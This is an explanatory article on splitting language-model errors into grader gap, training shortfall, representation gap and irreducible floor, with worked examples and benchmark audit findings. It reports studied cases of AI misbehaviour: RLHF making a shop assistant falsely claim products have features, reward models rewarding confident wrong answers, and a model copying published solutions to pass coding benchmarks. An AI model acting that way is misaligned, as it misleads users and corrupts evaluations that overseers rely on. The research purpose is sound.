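# Separating reward-model error, policy limits and irreducible noise in language model errors

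## The three sources of error and where they enter training

Companies usually train the language models behind chatbots in two phases, first on a very large body of writing and then on scores that a person or another program gives to the model's answers. The finished models still make mistakes, which come from three sources. Some mistakes occur because the scoring rewarded the wrong answers (reward-model error). Some occur because the model could not represent the right behaviour or did not learn it (policy limits). Others occur because careful people disagree about the right answer or because the information available to the model is not enough to determine it (irreducible noise). Error attribution means working out how much of a model's error rate comes from each source.

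### How a developer trains a model against a grader

An assistant that answers factual questions ("When was this person born?") and advice questions ("Which of these phones should I buy?") starts as a model pretrained on a huge collection of documents. A program first cuts the documents into tokens, which are frequent sequences of letters, often shorter than a word. The model then learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In doing so, it picks up grammar, facts and some reasoning, but also a tendency to make plausible things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this would happen even if every document were true, because a model that fits the overall pattern of language well will also give some probability to false statements that fit the pattern.

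The next stage is post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard version. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good answers that people wrote. Then annotators compare pairs of answers. In one example from the survey, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. From many such comparisons, a reward model learns to assign a single score to any prompt and answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model to produce higher-scoring answers more often.

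The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A hundred replies to the same question are a hundred draws from that distribution. The grader is whatever scores the outputs. Here it is a reward model, but in mathematics it is often a checker that compares the final answer with a key, and in programming it is often a set of tests that runs the code.

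A reward model only approximates what the developer wants, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding the places where the two differ. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that when training optimizes the reward too hard, the reward typically keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines. His examples include policies that drift into long, confident-sounding answers and policies that repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model.

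The classic guard against this is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The training program compares how likely an answer is under the current policy with how likely it was under the starting model, and reduces the reward by an amount that grows with the gap. An answer that the starting model would almost never have given needs a high score to outweigh the penalty. The penalty's strength matters for attribution because a strong penalty can keep the starting model's mistakes in place, while a weak one gives the policy more room to pick up the grader's.

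Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large models from 2026, were trained without the penalty. He also notes that rewards from a checker are much less prone to over-optimisation than rewards from a learned model. The assistant in this example uses a learned reward model, so over-optimisation remains a concern.

A developer can also use a grader without training the model. In best-of-N, the developer draws N answers to one prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Lambert points out that this does not change the model. Rejection sampling does, because the developer then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers. The grader's errors still affect best-of-N. If the answer that scored 0.7 is false and the one that scored 0.5 is true, the user gets the false one.

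### What counts as an error

Somebody has to decide which outputs are wrong. The target classifier is the rule that sorts every pair of prompt and output into acceptable or error, as the designers intend. Given such a rule, Kalai and colleagues define a model's error rate as the total probability that it puts on errors:

error rate = Σ μ(x) · π(y | x), summed over every pair (x, y) that the target classifier marks as an error

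Here μ(x) is the share of all prompts that are x, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y. If one question makes up 1% of prompts and the policy gets it wrong 30% of the time, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the total error rate.

The target classifier exists only as an intention, so nobody can look it up. The best available stand-in is a reference judgement, such as the verdict of several experts with no time limit. Reference judgements are expensive, so training usually relies on a cheaper signal. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) kept the reference judgement separate from the training signal in a programming experiment. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, about 34 on average. Human evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The training reward came from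 only the two simplest tests.

A program that passes those two tests and fails a harder one is a false positive, a wrong output that the grader accepts. A false negative is a right output that the grader rejects, such as a correct answer that loses marks for opening with "I'm not entirely sure". Reward models give scores rather than verdicts, so the two errors often occur together, when a wrong answer outscores a right one. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, so a false positive that the policy happens to produce can spread, whereas a false negative removes a good answer from those that training would reinforce.

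The vocabulary is worth keeping, but Wen and colleagues' further finding that training made human evaluators accept wrong outputs more often is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs in the training setup may explain much of it. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

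### Three wrong answers

Suppose the assistant gives these replies on the same afternoon.

| Question | Reply | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cheapest of these phones support 5G? | Yes. | No |
| How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK? | 2 | 1 |
| What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | 03-07 | A date in autumn |

The second and third are real replies that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, in May 2025. The first is invented, modelled on an experiment described below. All three are short, fluent and wrong, with no sign of doubt. A reader could not tell from the replies alone that they have different causes.

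If an assistant says a phone has 5G when the product sheet in front of it says otherwise, missing information did not cause the error. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of case in *Machine Bullshit*, using a simulated shop where the user wants a feature and the assistant can see whether the cheapest product has it. When the product lacked the feature, the small model Llama-3-8b claimed otherwise 11.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning aimed at immediate user satisfaction, the figure rose to 67.9%.

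To check whether training had confused the model about the facts, the researchers asked it the question in multiple-choice form and measured the probability it gave each option. By that measure, the model was mostly not confused about the truth but had stopped reporting it. The probabilities are a rough proxy for what a model "believes", and a small model trained purely to please is an extreme case, so the size of the jump may not carry over to other assistants. The mechanism is clear enough, though: training rewarded a false "yes" more than a true "no".

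Graders can also favour confidence for its own sake, and part of that preference seems to come from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters in the preference data were also biased against hedges, but they did not particularly favour emphasis. The problem persists in better reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a standard ranking, and all of them preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge in front. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

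When asked to count a letter in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as eight separate letters, so it has to have learned which letters each token contains. This is harder to learn because a word's tokens change with capital letters, spaces and punctuation. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, counted 22 distinct GPT-4 tokens across a handful of ways of writing "strawberry".

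Their experiment also gives a good reason not to attribute this kind of error to the reward model. They pretrained pairs of small models on the same data, without a reward model, and added spelling information to the tokens in one model of each pair. When asked how many times R occurs in "strawberry", the largest ordinary model answered "2" and its counterpart answered "3". On a wider letter-counting test, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, which is still poor. So this kind of error can exist before a reward model is used.

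A model that reads tokens could still, in principle, count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, so a model could store a number for each token and add them up. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a relative of V3 that reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and gets the count right. Further tests, described later, are needed to tell whether a particular model cannot represent the answer or has not learned it.

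When asked three times for a person's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt told it to answer only if it knew. A birthday can't be inferred from a person's name, so the model has to have seen the date in its training text, where an obscure person's birthday may appear once or never. A larger model trained on the same text would have no more information. Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about how often base models must err on such facts, which a later section covers.

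Advice questions also have irreducible noise. If half of a group of careful experts would tell a user to accept a job offer and the other half would tell the same user to decline, any single recommendation will look wrong to half of them. More training won't remove this error while the question stays the same.

### When one answer has two causes

Real errors often combine sources that the table separates. In another condition of Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, the assistant had no information about the feature. With training, the rate of confident claims that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The reply could be the same "Yes" as before, but now the answer is unavailable and training has taught the model to give one anyway.

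A model asked for a person's birthday can't know the date if it has no evidence for it, but it can say "I don't know". Whether a wrong date counts as irreducible error therefore depends on the scoring rule. If the rule accepts "I don't know", the model could have avoided the error, which may be partly due to a grader that encouraged guessing. Under all-or-nothing marking, where a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language model benchmarks they examined mark this way, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

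### Why the diagnosis matters

Each source of error needs a different fix, and the wrong one can take a lot of resources while changing little. The phone answer needs a better grader, which usually means better labels from annotators who check the product sheet and prefer an honest "no" to a pleasing "yes". A larger policy trained on the old reward model would still get a higher reward for the false answer. The letter count needs a more capable model, or one that gets spelling information or room to spell the word out. The birthday needs a source where the model can look up the date, or permission for the model to abstain.

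The scoring has to reflect that permission. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the question itself. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a mistake loses nine, so a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This suits questions about birthdays, but for letter counting it could teach a model to decline questions it could have worked out.

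Correcting a known bias in reward models can create the opposite bias. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, and developers built newer training sets to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models are now biased against long answers. When a correct solution to a school maths problem gets wordier, these models become more likely to score a shorter, wrong solution above it.

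## Splitting the total error into parts that add up

A developer who can afford either a better grader or a larger model needs to know how many errors each would remove. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of prompts wrong by the reference judgement. The developer can divide that 20% by comparing the assistant with a series of better predictors, each free of one more source of error than the last.

### Four error rates and the gaps between them

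The figures in this example are invented.

| Predictor | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The deployed policy, trained with the actual grader | 20% |
| The policy that the same training produces with the reference judgement as grader | 14% |
| The best policy in the policy class | 11% |
| The best possible predictor with the same information | 7% |

The policy class is every policy that one architecture of a given size can express, including policies that no training run would ever find. The last rate is the floor, the error that remains for any predictor, however large, given the stated information and scoring rule. Subtracting each rate from the one above it splits the total:

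20 = (20 − 14) + (14 − 11) + (11 − 7) + 7 = 6 + 3 + 4 + 7

The 6 points are the grader gap, the extra error from training with the actual grader instead of the reference judgement. False claims about 5G belong here if training rewarded them. The 3 points are the training shortfall. The architecture could do better, but there was too little data, the optimisation stopped short, or the policy never produced a good answer for training to reinforce. The 4 points are the representation gap, which more training can't close unless the developer changes the model. The last 7 points are the floor. A wrong birthday belongs here if the scoring rule requires a date and nothing available to the model reveals the right one.

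This is a telescoping sum. The 14 and the 11 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The parts therefore always add up to the total, and the fact that they do is no evidence that they are right. If the developer wrongly put the error of the best policy in the class at 9% instead of 11%, the parts would be 6, 5, 2 and 7, which also add up to 20.

All four rates have to use the same prompts, reference judgement and scoring rule. If the 14% came from an easier set of questions, part of the 6-point grader gap would come from the difference in questions.

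The representation gap can't be negative, because the best possible predictor is at least as good as the best policy in the class. The training shortfall can't be negative either, because the trained policy is in the class. The grader gap can be negative, because a reward model gives some score to every answer, whereas a strict pass-or-fail reference judgement might fail nearly all of the early answers and leave the policy with little to learn from.

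The gaps are also net figures. On 1,000 prompts, the deployed policy makes 200 errors and the policy trained on the reference judgement makes 140. The change of grader may have fixed 85 wrong answers and broken 25 correct ones, so we can't pick out exactly 60 of the 200 errors and attribute them to the grader.

"The same training" also needs a definition, mainly because of the KL penalty. A developer who distrusts a grader will often set a strong penalty. If the rerun keeps that penalty, any of the starting model's mistakes that the penalty preserves stay in the 14% and count towards the training shortfall, so the grader gap measures only the grader's own effect. If the developer relaxes the penalty because the reference judgement deserves more trust, the rerun might reach 12%, and the grader gap becomes 8 points. That gap also includes the errors caused by having to work around a bad grader.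 Either choice is reasonable as long as the developer states which one the figure reflects.

### The classical split has no grader in it

Most of this is an old idea from statistics. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the extra error of a trained predictor over the best possible one and divide it into three parts:

- Approximation error is the extra error of the best predictor in the chosen family.
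- Estimation error comes from picking the member of the family that does best on a limited set of examples, which may not be the one that does best in general.
- Optimisation error comes from stopping the training algorithm before it has found even that member.

Approximation error corresponds to the representation gap. Estimation and optimisation error together make up the training shortfall. Reinforcement learning adds the problem of exploration, because a policy learns only from answers it has tried. The floor is the Bayes error, which is the error of the best possible predictor.

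The grader gap has no counterpart in Bottou and Bousquet's setting. There, training and test labels come from the same source, so a predictor that fits the training labels perfectly is at least fitted to the right target, whereas a policy that fits a reward model perfectly may not be.

Changing one part usually changes another. A larger family of predictors has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, because it has more ways to fit chance patterns in a limited sample. When computing time is the limit, less careful optimisation can reduce the total error because it leaves time to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet compared four training algorithms and found that the stochastic ones, which update the model after each example, were the worst at optimisation but gave the best results on new data.

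Not every decomposition in this literature is a sum. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the same three sources but derive an upper limit on the error. Their statistical term is the largest difference between training error and true error for any network in the class, and they count it twice, once for the trained network and once for the network they compare it with. In the example, the policy trained on the reference judgement is 7 points above the floor. If the largest difference were 5 points and the optimisation error 1 point, the limit would be 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 points. That is a valid guarantee, but it would be a mistake to report that "10 of the 15 points" come from limited data, when the policy has only 7 points to explain. (Bias and variance over repeated samples are a different pair again, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes, similar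 to approximation and estimation error but not identical.)

The grader gap can itself be split, because a reward model is also a trained network. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, lists approximation error from a reward model that can't fit people's preferences, estimation error from one that overfits its comparisons, and optimisation error in the policy. He says it is an open research question which of these causes the familiar failures of over-optimised chatbots. The 6-point gap measures the error due to the grader but doesn't identify its cause.

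### Two theories of error in RLHF

Two papers from early 2026 work out decompositions for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) itself. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, compare a trained policy with the best one. They score a policy by its average reward minus the KL penalty, so their terms are amounts of reward, not error rates. There are three:

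- Concentration error is the difference between the best score achievable on the training prompts and the best achievable on all prompts.
- Optimisation error is how far the trained policy falls below the best score on the training prompts.
- Generalisation error is the difference between the trained policy's score on the training prompts and its score on all prompts.

If these differences kept their signs, they would telescope as the error rates do. Li and colleagues take absolute values, so the sum is an upper limit.

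All three terms in Li and colleagues' split are parts of the training shortfall. Li and colleagues assume that training uses the true rewards, which removes the grader gap, and that the policy class contains the best policy, which removes the representation gap. An engineer who used this split to explain a chatbot's errors would be assuming, before looking at any data, that the grader was not at fault.

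The theory gives some idea of how far more prompts and training steps would reduce the shortfall. For plain gradient ascent, the limit on the shortfall shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) + T^(−1/4), where n is the number of prompts and T the number of training steps. Halving the first term takes four times as many prompts. Halving the second takes 16 times as many steps, or 256 times as many for the stochastic version, where the exponent is −1/8. These guarantees assume a simplified reward, a weighted sum of fixed features, and Li and colleagues checked them in simulations with 24 and 32 features. By comparison, a reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 features available, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

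Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, do include a faulty reward model. They study the difference between the score a developer measures for a policy and the score it deserves. Part of the difference comes from testing on a limited sample of prompts and answers. Another part comes from clipping, a common trick that caps the KL penalty on very unusual answers. The rest is what they call reward shift, and they prove this limit on it:

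reward-shift error ≤ C × (the reward model's typical error on its own training data)

"Typical error" means the square root of the average squared error. C measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the answers in the reward model's training data. It equals 1 if the two have the same distribution and grows as the distributions become more different. Suppose overconfident answers made up 1% of the reward model's training data and make up 30% of the trained policy's answers, with the mix otherwise unchanged. Then C is √(0.3²/0.01 + 0.7²/0.99), or about 3.1. A reward model whose typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by as much as 0.31 on the policy's average score. If the policy produces a kind of answer that was absent from the data, the theorem gives no limit on this error.

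This explains why a reward model that did well in its own tests can still do damage. Reward-shift error differs from the grader gap, though. It compares two ways of scoring the same policy, whereas the grader gap is how far apart two policies score under the same reward. A reward model that overrated every answer by 0.2 would have a reward-shift error of 0.2 but a grader gap of zero, because training depends only on which answers score higher than others. Liu and colleagues make the related point that the standard training data, which compares pairs of answers, can reveal only differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

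### When a better grader and a larger model interact

The developer in the example now also trains a larger policy with each of the two graders. The original policy is the small one.

| | Actual grader | Reference judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy | 20% | 14% |
| Large policy | 17% | 8% |

Replacing the grader and enlarging the policy together reduce the error rate by 12 percentage points, from 20% to 8%. The grader's share of that reduction depends on which change comes first. If the developer replaces the grader first, that removes 6 points and enlarging the policy removes the other 6. If the developer enlarges the policy first, that removes 3 points and replacing the grader removes the other 9.

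A plausible reason is that a larger policy trained with a flawed grader uses part of its extra ability to produce what the grader wrongly rewards. The interaction could also run in the opposite direction. Lambert includes larger policies among the remedies for over-optimisation because they can raise their reward while staying closer to the starting model. The direction of the interaction therefore needs to be measured.

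If a single figure for each change is necessary, the usual compromise is to average over the orders:

grader: (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5

size: (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5

This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's winnings among members who achieve more together than apart. It treats the two changes alike, and their shares always add up to the total, here 12. The number of trained policies required doubles with each added change, from four for two changes to eight for three and 1,024 for ten.

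The Shapley value shares credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to which change to make next. It credits the grader with 7.5 points, a gain that no single experiment in the table shows. A developer with the small policy and money for one change should compare the 6 points from a new grader with the 3 from a larger policy. A developer who already has the large policy should expect 9 points from a new grader. Reporting the interaction separately avoids this problem. The grader alone then accounts for 6 points, size alone for 3, and changing both adds another 3.

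The terms of the telescoping sum also depend on the order of replacement. The sum replaces the grader while the policy is still small, which gives a grader gap of 6 points. For the large policy, the gap accounts for 9 of the 17 points of error, more than half, even though the reward model is the same. An attribution describes one policy trained in one way, so the developer can't carry it over to the next model.

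The effect of size also differs from the representation gap, because enlarging the policy reduced the training shortfall too. With the reference judgement as grader, the large policy is only 1 point above the floor, and that point includes both its representation gap and its training shortfall. Enlargement must therefore have removed at least 3 of the small policy's 4 points of representation gap and at least 2 of its 3 points of training shortfall.

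### Why transcripts alone can't settle the question

An outsider who can only read the assistant's answers cannot make any of these comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is worse than a shortage of data. They asked whether an observer could work out what people want by watching what they do. They model a person as having a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and biases.

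Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is trivial because the planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. The behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. Longer observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

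With the grader as the reward function and the training process as the planner, the same difficulty applies to a language model. Suppose an assistant always claims that phones have 5G. Each of these explanations fits every transcript:

- Training ignores the grader and would have produced this assistant anyway.
- Training follows the grader perfectly, and the grader gives top marks to exactly what the assistant does.
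- Training seeks out the lowest score, and the grader gives its lowest marks to exactly what the assistant does.

The explanation most people would find natural, a somewhat biased grader and a somewhat imperfect training process, fits no better than these three.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. A contrived one adds only a few lines, such as "ignore the grader and do this", so it is always close to the shortest possible. Adding two minus signs to an explanation also gives a mirror image that is about equally simple, in which the grader has the opposite preferences and training pursues the opposite of what the grader rewards.

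A weaker step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that the reasonable explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the contrived ones. They support it with the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. The conjecture could be false. If a person's real wants and biases generate the behaviour, describing them might also be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The contrived explanations would then be longer, but only by a few lines of code, and the mirror-image explanation would still be just as simple as the true one.

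### What a developer can do that an observer can't

Reading an agent's code can help identify its goals when its behavior doesn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she is winning, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he is winning. An observer can't tell which from the call alone. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above half, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below half. This would identify the right explanation, as long as the names in the code mean what they appear to mean.

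Unlike a person, a training process has a separate, identifiable grader, which is a program the developer built or chose. The developer can give it a false "yes" and a true "no" and compare the scores, so nobody has to infer what it rewards from the assistant's behaviour.

Inspection alone doesn't show what caused an error. The grader might give high scores to wrong letter counts, but models trained without a reward model miscount letters too. To find the cause, the developer has to replace the grader, train again and see what changes. An observer of human behaviour can't do this experiment, which distinguishes between explanations that fit the transcripts equally well. If the grader had no effect on training, the new policy would still have an error rate of 20%. If training favoured answers with low scores, a trustworthy grader would make the assistant worse. If training fitted the policy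 perfectly to any grader, using the reference judgement would lower the error rate to 11%, the best that a policy of this size can do. The error rate in the example is 14%, which contradicts all three explanations.

The conclusion depends on changing nothing but the grader. Two runs with the same grader can differ by chance, so a single pair of runs may be misleading. If a developer can afford only a tenth as many expert judgements for the second run, the shortage of data would raise that run's error rate and make the grader gap look too small.

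The 11% for the best policy in the class and the 7% floor require further assumptions, because no training run produces them. If a trained policy made 12% errors, the developer would know that the best policy in its class is at least that good, but not how much better it is. The floor depends on what information the developer counts as available to the assistant, and giving the assistant a search engine would lower it. So the developer can measure the 6-point grader gap and the 14 points that remain, but has to estimate how those 14 divide into 3, 4 and 7.

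Experiments on the model can't supply the reference judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they express a view about what is good or reasonable and can't be derived from observation alone. If the experts behind the reference judgement shared the raters' dislike of hedged answers, replacing the reward model with the experts' verdicts would change little. The grader gap would be close to zero, and the grader would appear to be good even though the assistant had learned to sound overconfident.

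## Checking the reference judgements before blaming the model

Every figure in the breakdown depends on the reference judgements, so a developer should first decide what counts as an error and measure how often those judgements are wrong.

### Choices to make before scoring

Counting "I don't know" as an error can raise the error rate a lot. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 birthday questions, answers 600 correctly and 250 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 150. Its error rate is 40% if abstaining counts as an error and 25% if it doesn't. Among the 850 questions it answered, the error rate is 29%. Any of these measures can be sensible, but a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can make the floor look larger or smaller.

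Sometimes abstaining is the only right answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of the medical calculation benchmark MedCalc, found questions whose official answer should have been "N/A". It recommends keeping these questions, changing their answers and telling the model that abstaining may be correct.

The developer also has to decide whether a right answer with bad reasoning counts as an error. A student who cancels the 6s in 16/64 gets 1/4, which happens to be correct. This is an error if the target classifier requires valid reasoning, but not if it covers only final answers. Under the stricter rule, a grader that accepts the solution after checking only the final answer has produced a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*. That rule makes sense for a maths tutor, but somebody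 then has to mark the reasoning. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, human reviewers fully accepted 45 of the 50 automatic proof grades they checked.

The last choice is what information the model may use. SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, gives a model a real software repository and a description of a change, then runs hidden tests on the model's code. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks. A user who just wants working code may be happy with a copied fix, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have written one.

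Blocking internet access doesn't remove what a model has memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

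### How often answer keys and tests are wrong

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent errors into three groups. Either the model's answer is wrong, or the evaluator failed to recognise a right answer, or the question or its official solution is defective. Only the first is a genuine model error. (An automatic evaluator is called a judge from here on, to distinguish it from the grader used in training.)

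Defective questions are common even in prestigious benchmarks. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a set of very hard maths problems, lists corrections to 135 problems across all its tiers and the removal of 12 more. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the original total as 350, so the corrections and removals together affected 42% of the problems.

Scoring can be wrong even when the answer key is right. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined 100 school maths questions from GSM8K as scored by HELM, a widely used evaluation suite. About 30 were invalid. Only about one of those had a wrong key, and nearly all the others had grading faults.

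An estimated 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and scientific knowledge, have errors, according to research cited in *Jais 3* (2026). Error rates vary a lot between subjects. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 13.2% of maths tasks, 14.1% of coding tasks, 25.7% of science tasks and 41.5% of medical tasks. These figures are rough, because when people reviewed 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed only 73%, or 91% counting partial matches. The agent also misses faults. On one coding benchmark, it found 14 of the 21 that the maintainers had fixed independently.

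Reference judgements can be wrong even for formal proofs, where a program such as Lean checks every step. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks with 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were vacuous, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them. The total counts findings, so it doesn't give the share of faulty problems.

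In coding, the usual problem is a test that requires something missing from the task description. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 tasks. The task is to stop a date selector from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the program to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that prevents the crash but returns something else fails.

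Three audits of SWE-Bench Pro report different rates of such faults, and much of the difference comes from what each audit counted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges compare each description with its tests, and both judges flagged 35% as too strict. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66%. Of those 480 tasks, 247 had defects in the grading setup or software environment, and 21 were miscellaneous. The other 212 had faulty descriptions or tests and make up 29% of the benchmark.

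### Why bad questions matter more for better models

Suppose the answer key rejects the right answer on 3% of a benchmark's questions. If a model has a measured error rate of 30%, these faults in the key account for at most a tenth of its measured errors. If another model has a measured error rate of 4% on the same benchmark, they may account for three-quarters.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Those tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the best model at the time was failing 19%. The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the hard tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu also flagged hard tasks far more often in their own audit. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading submissions solved, compared with 5% of the tasks that at least 90%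 of the submissions solved.

Faulty questions can distort error rates even when they barely affect rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026) audited a medical benchmark and removed 125 suspect questions. The order of the twelve models hardly changed, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's measured error rate fell by almost a quarter, from 13.2% to 10.1%. That change matters to a developer attributing errors, even if a customer choosing between models could ignore it.

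Checking only the questions that the model got wrong can lower its measured error rate but never raise it. As *Jais 3* notes, such an audit misses defects in questions that every model passes, and a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer as the key. *From Small to Large* therefore included 60 random questions that all twelve models had answered correctly. It takes less work to find suspect questions by looking at which models get which questions right. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used such patterns to flag questions, and 81% of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the rest.

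Repairing tests can also introduce errors. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the tests on flagged tasks, and 61% of the solutions that had failed then passed. But when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed solutions passed, so some of the 61% may be incorrect solutions that passed only because the tests were looser. Stricter tests risk rejecting correct code instead. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, its new tests were tied to details of the official fix.

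### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

An AI judge can be wrong even when the answer key is sound. Suppose it marks 1,000 of the assistant's answers, 200 of which are wrong, and it passes 40% of the wrong answers and fails 2% of the right ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 864 | 136 | 1,000 |

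The developer sees only the bottom row. The pass rate is 86.4%, so the measured error rate is 13.6%, although the true rate is 20%.

If the developer knows the judge's own error rates, simple algebra recovers the true figure. Let A be the assistant's true accuracy, TPR the share of right answers that the judge passes (98%) and FPR the share of wrong answers that it passes (40%). Then:

pass rate = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR

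A = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.864 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.80

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The direction of this judge's bias depends on the model's accuracy. The judge overrates models less than about 95% accurate, because it passes more of their wrong answers than it fails right ones. Above about 95%, models give so few wrong answers that the judge underrates them.

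An imperfect judge also makes differences between models look smaller. The denominator, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's J and is 0.58 here. If the judge has the same error rates for two policies, the measured difference between them is 58% of the true one. The 6-point grader gap would look like 3.5 points.

The judge's error rates may well differ between the two policies, though, because training against a flawed grader can teach a policy to write wrong answers that the judge also passes. Suppose the judge passes 40% of the deployed policy's wrong answers but only 20% of those from the policy trained on the reference judgement. The measured error rates are then 13.6% and 12.9%, a grader gap of only 0.7 points. Correcting both policies with the 40% figure gives error rates of 20% and 18.8%, which widens the gap to only 1.2 points, when the true gap is 6.

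Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that judge error can reverse the ranking of two real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

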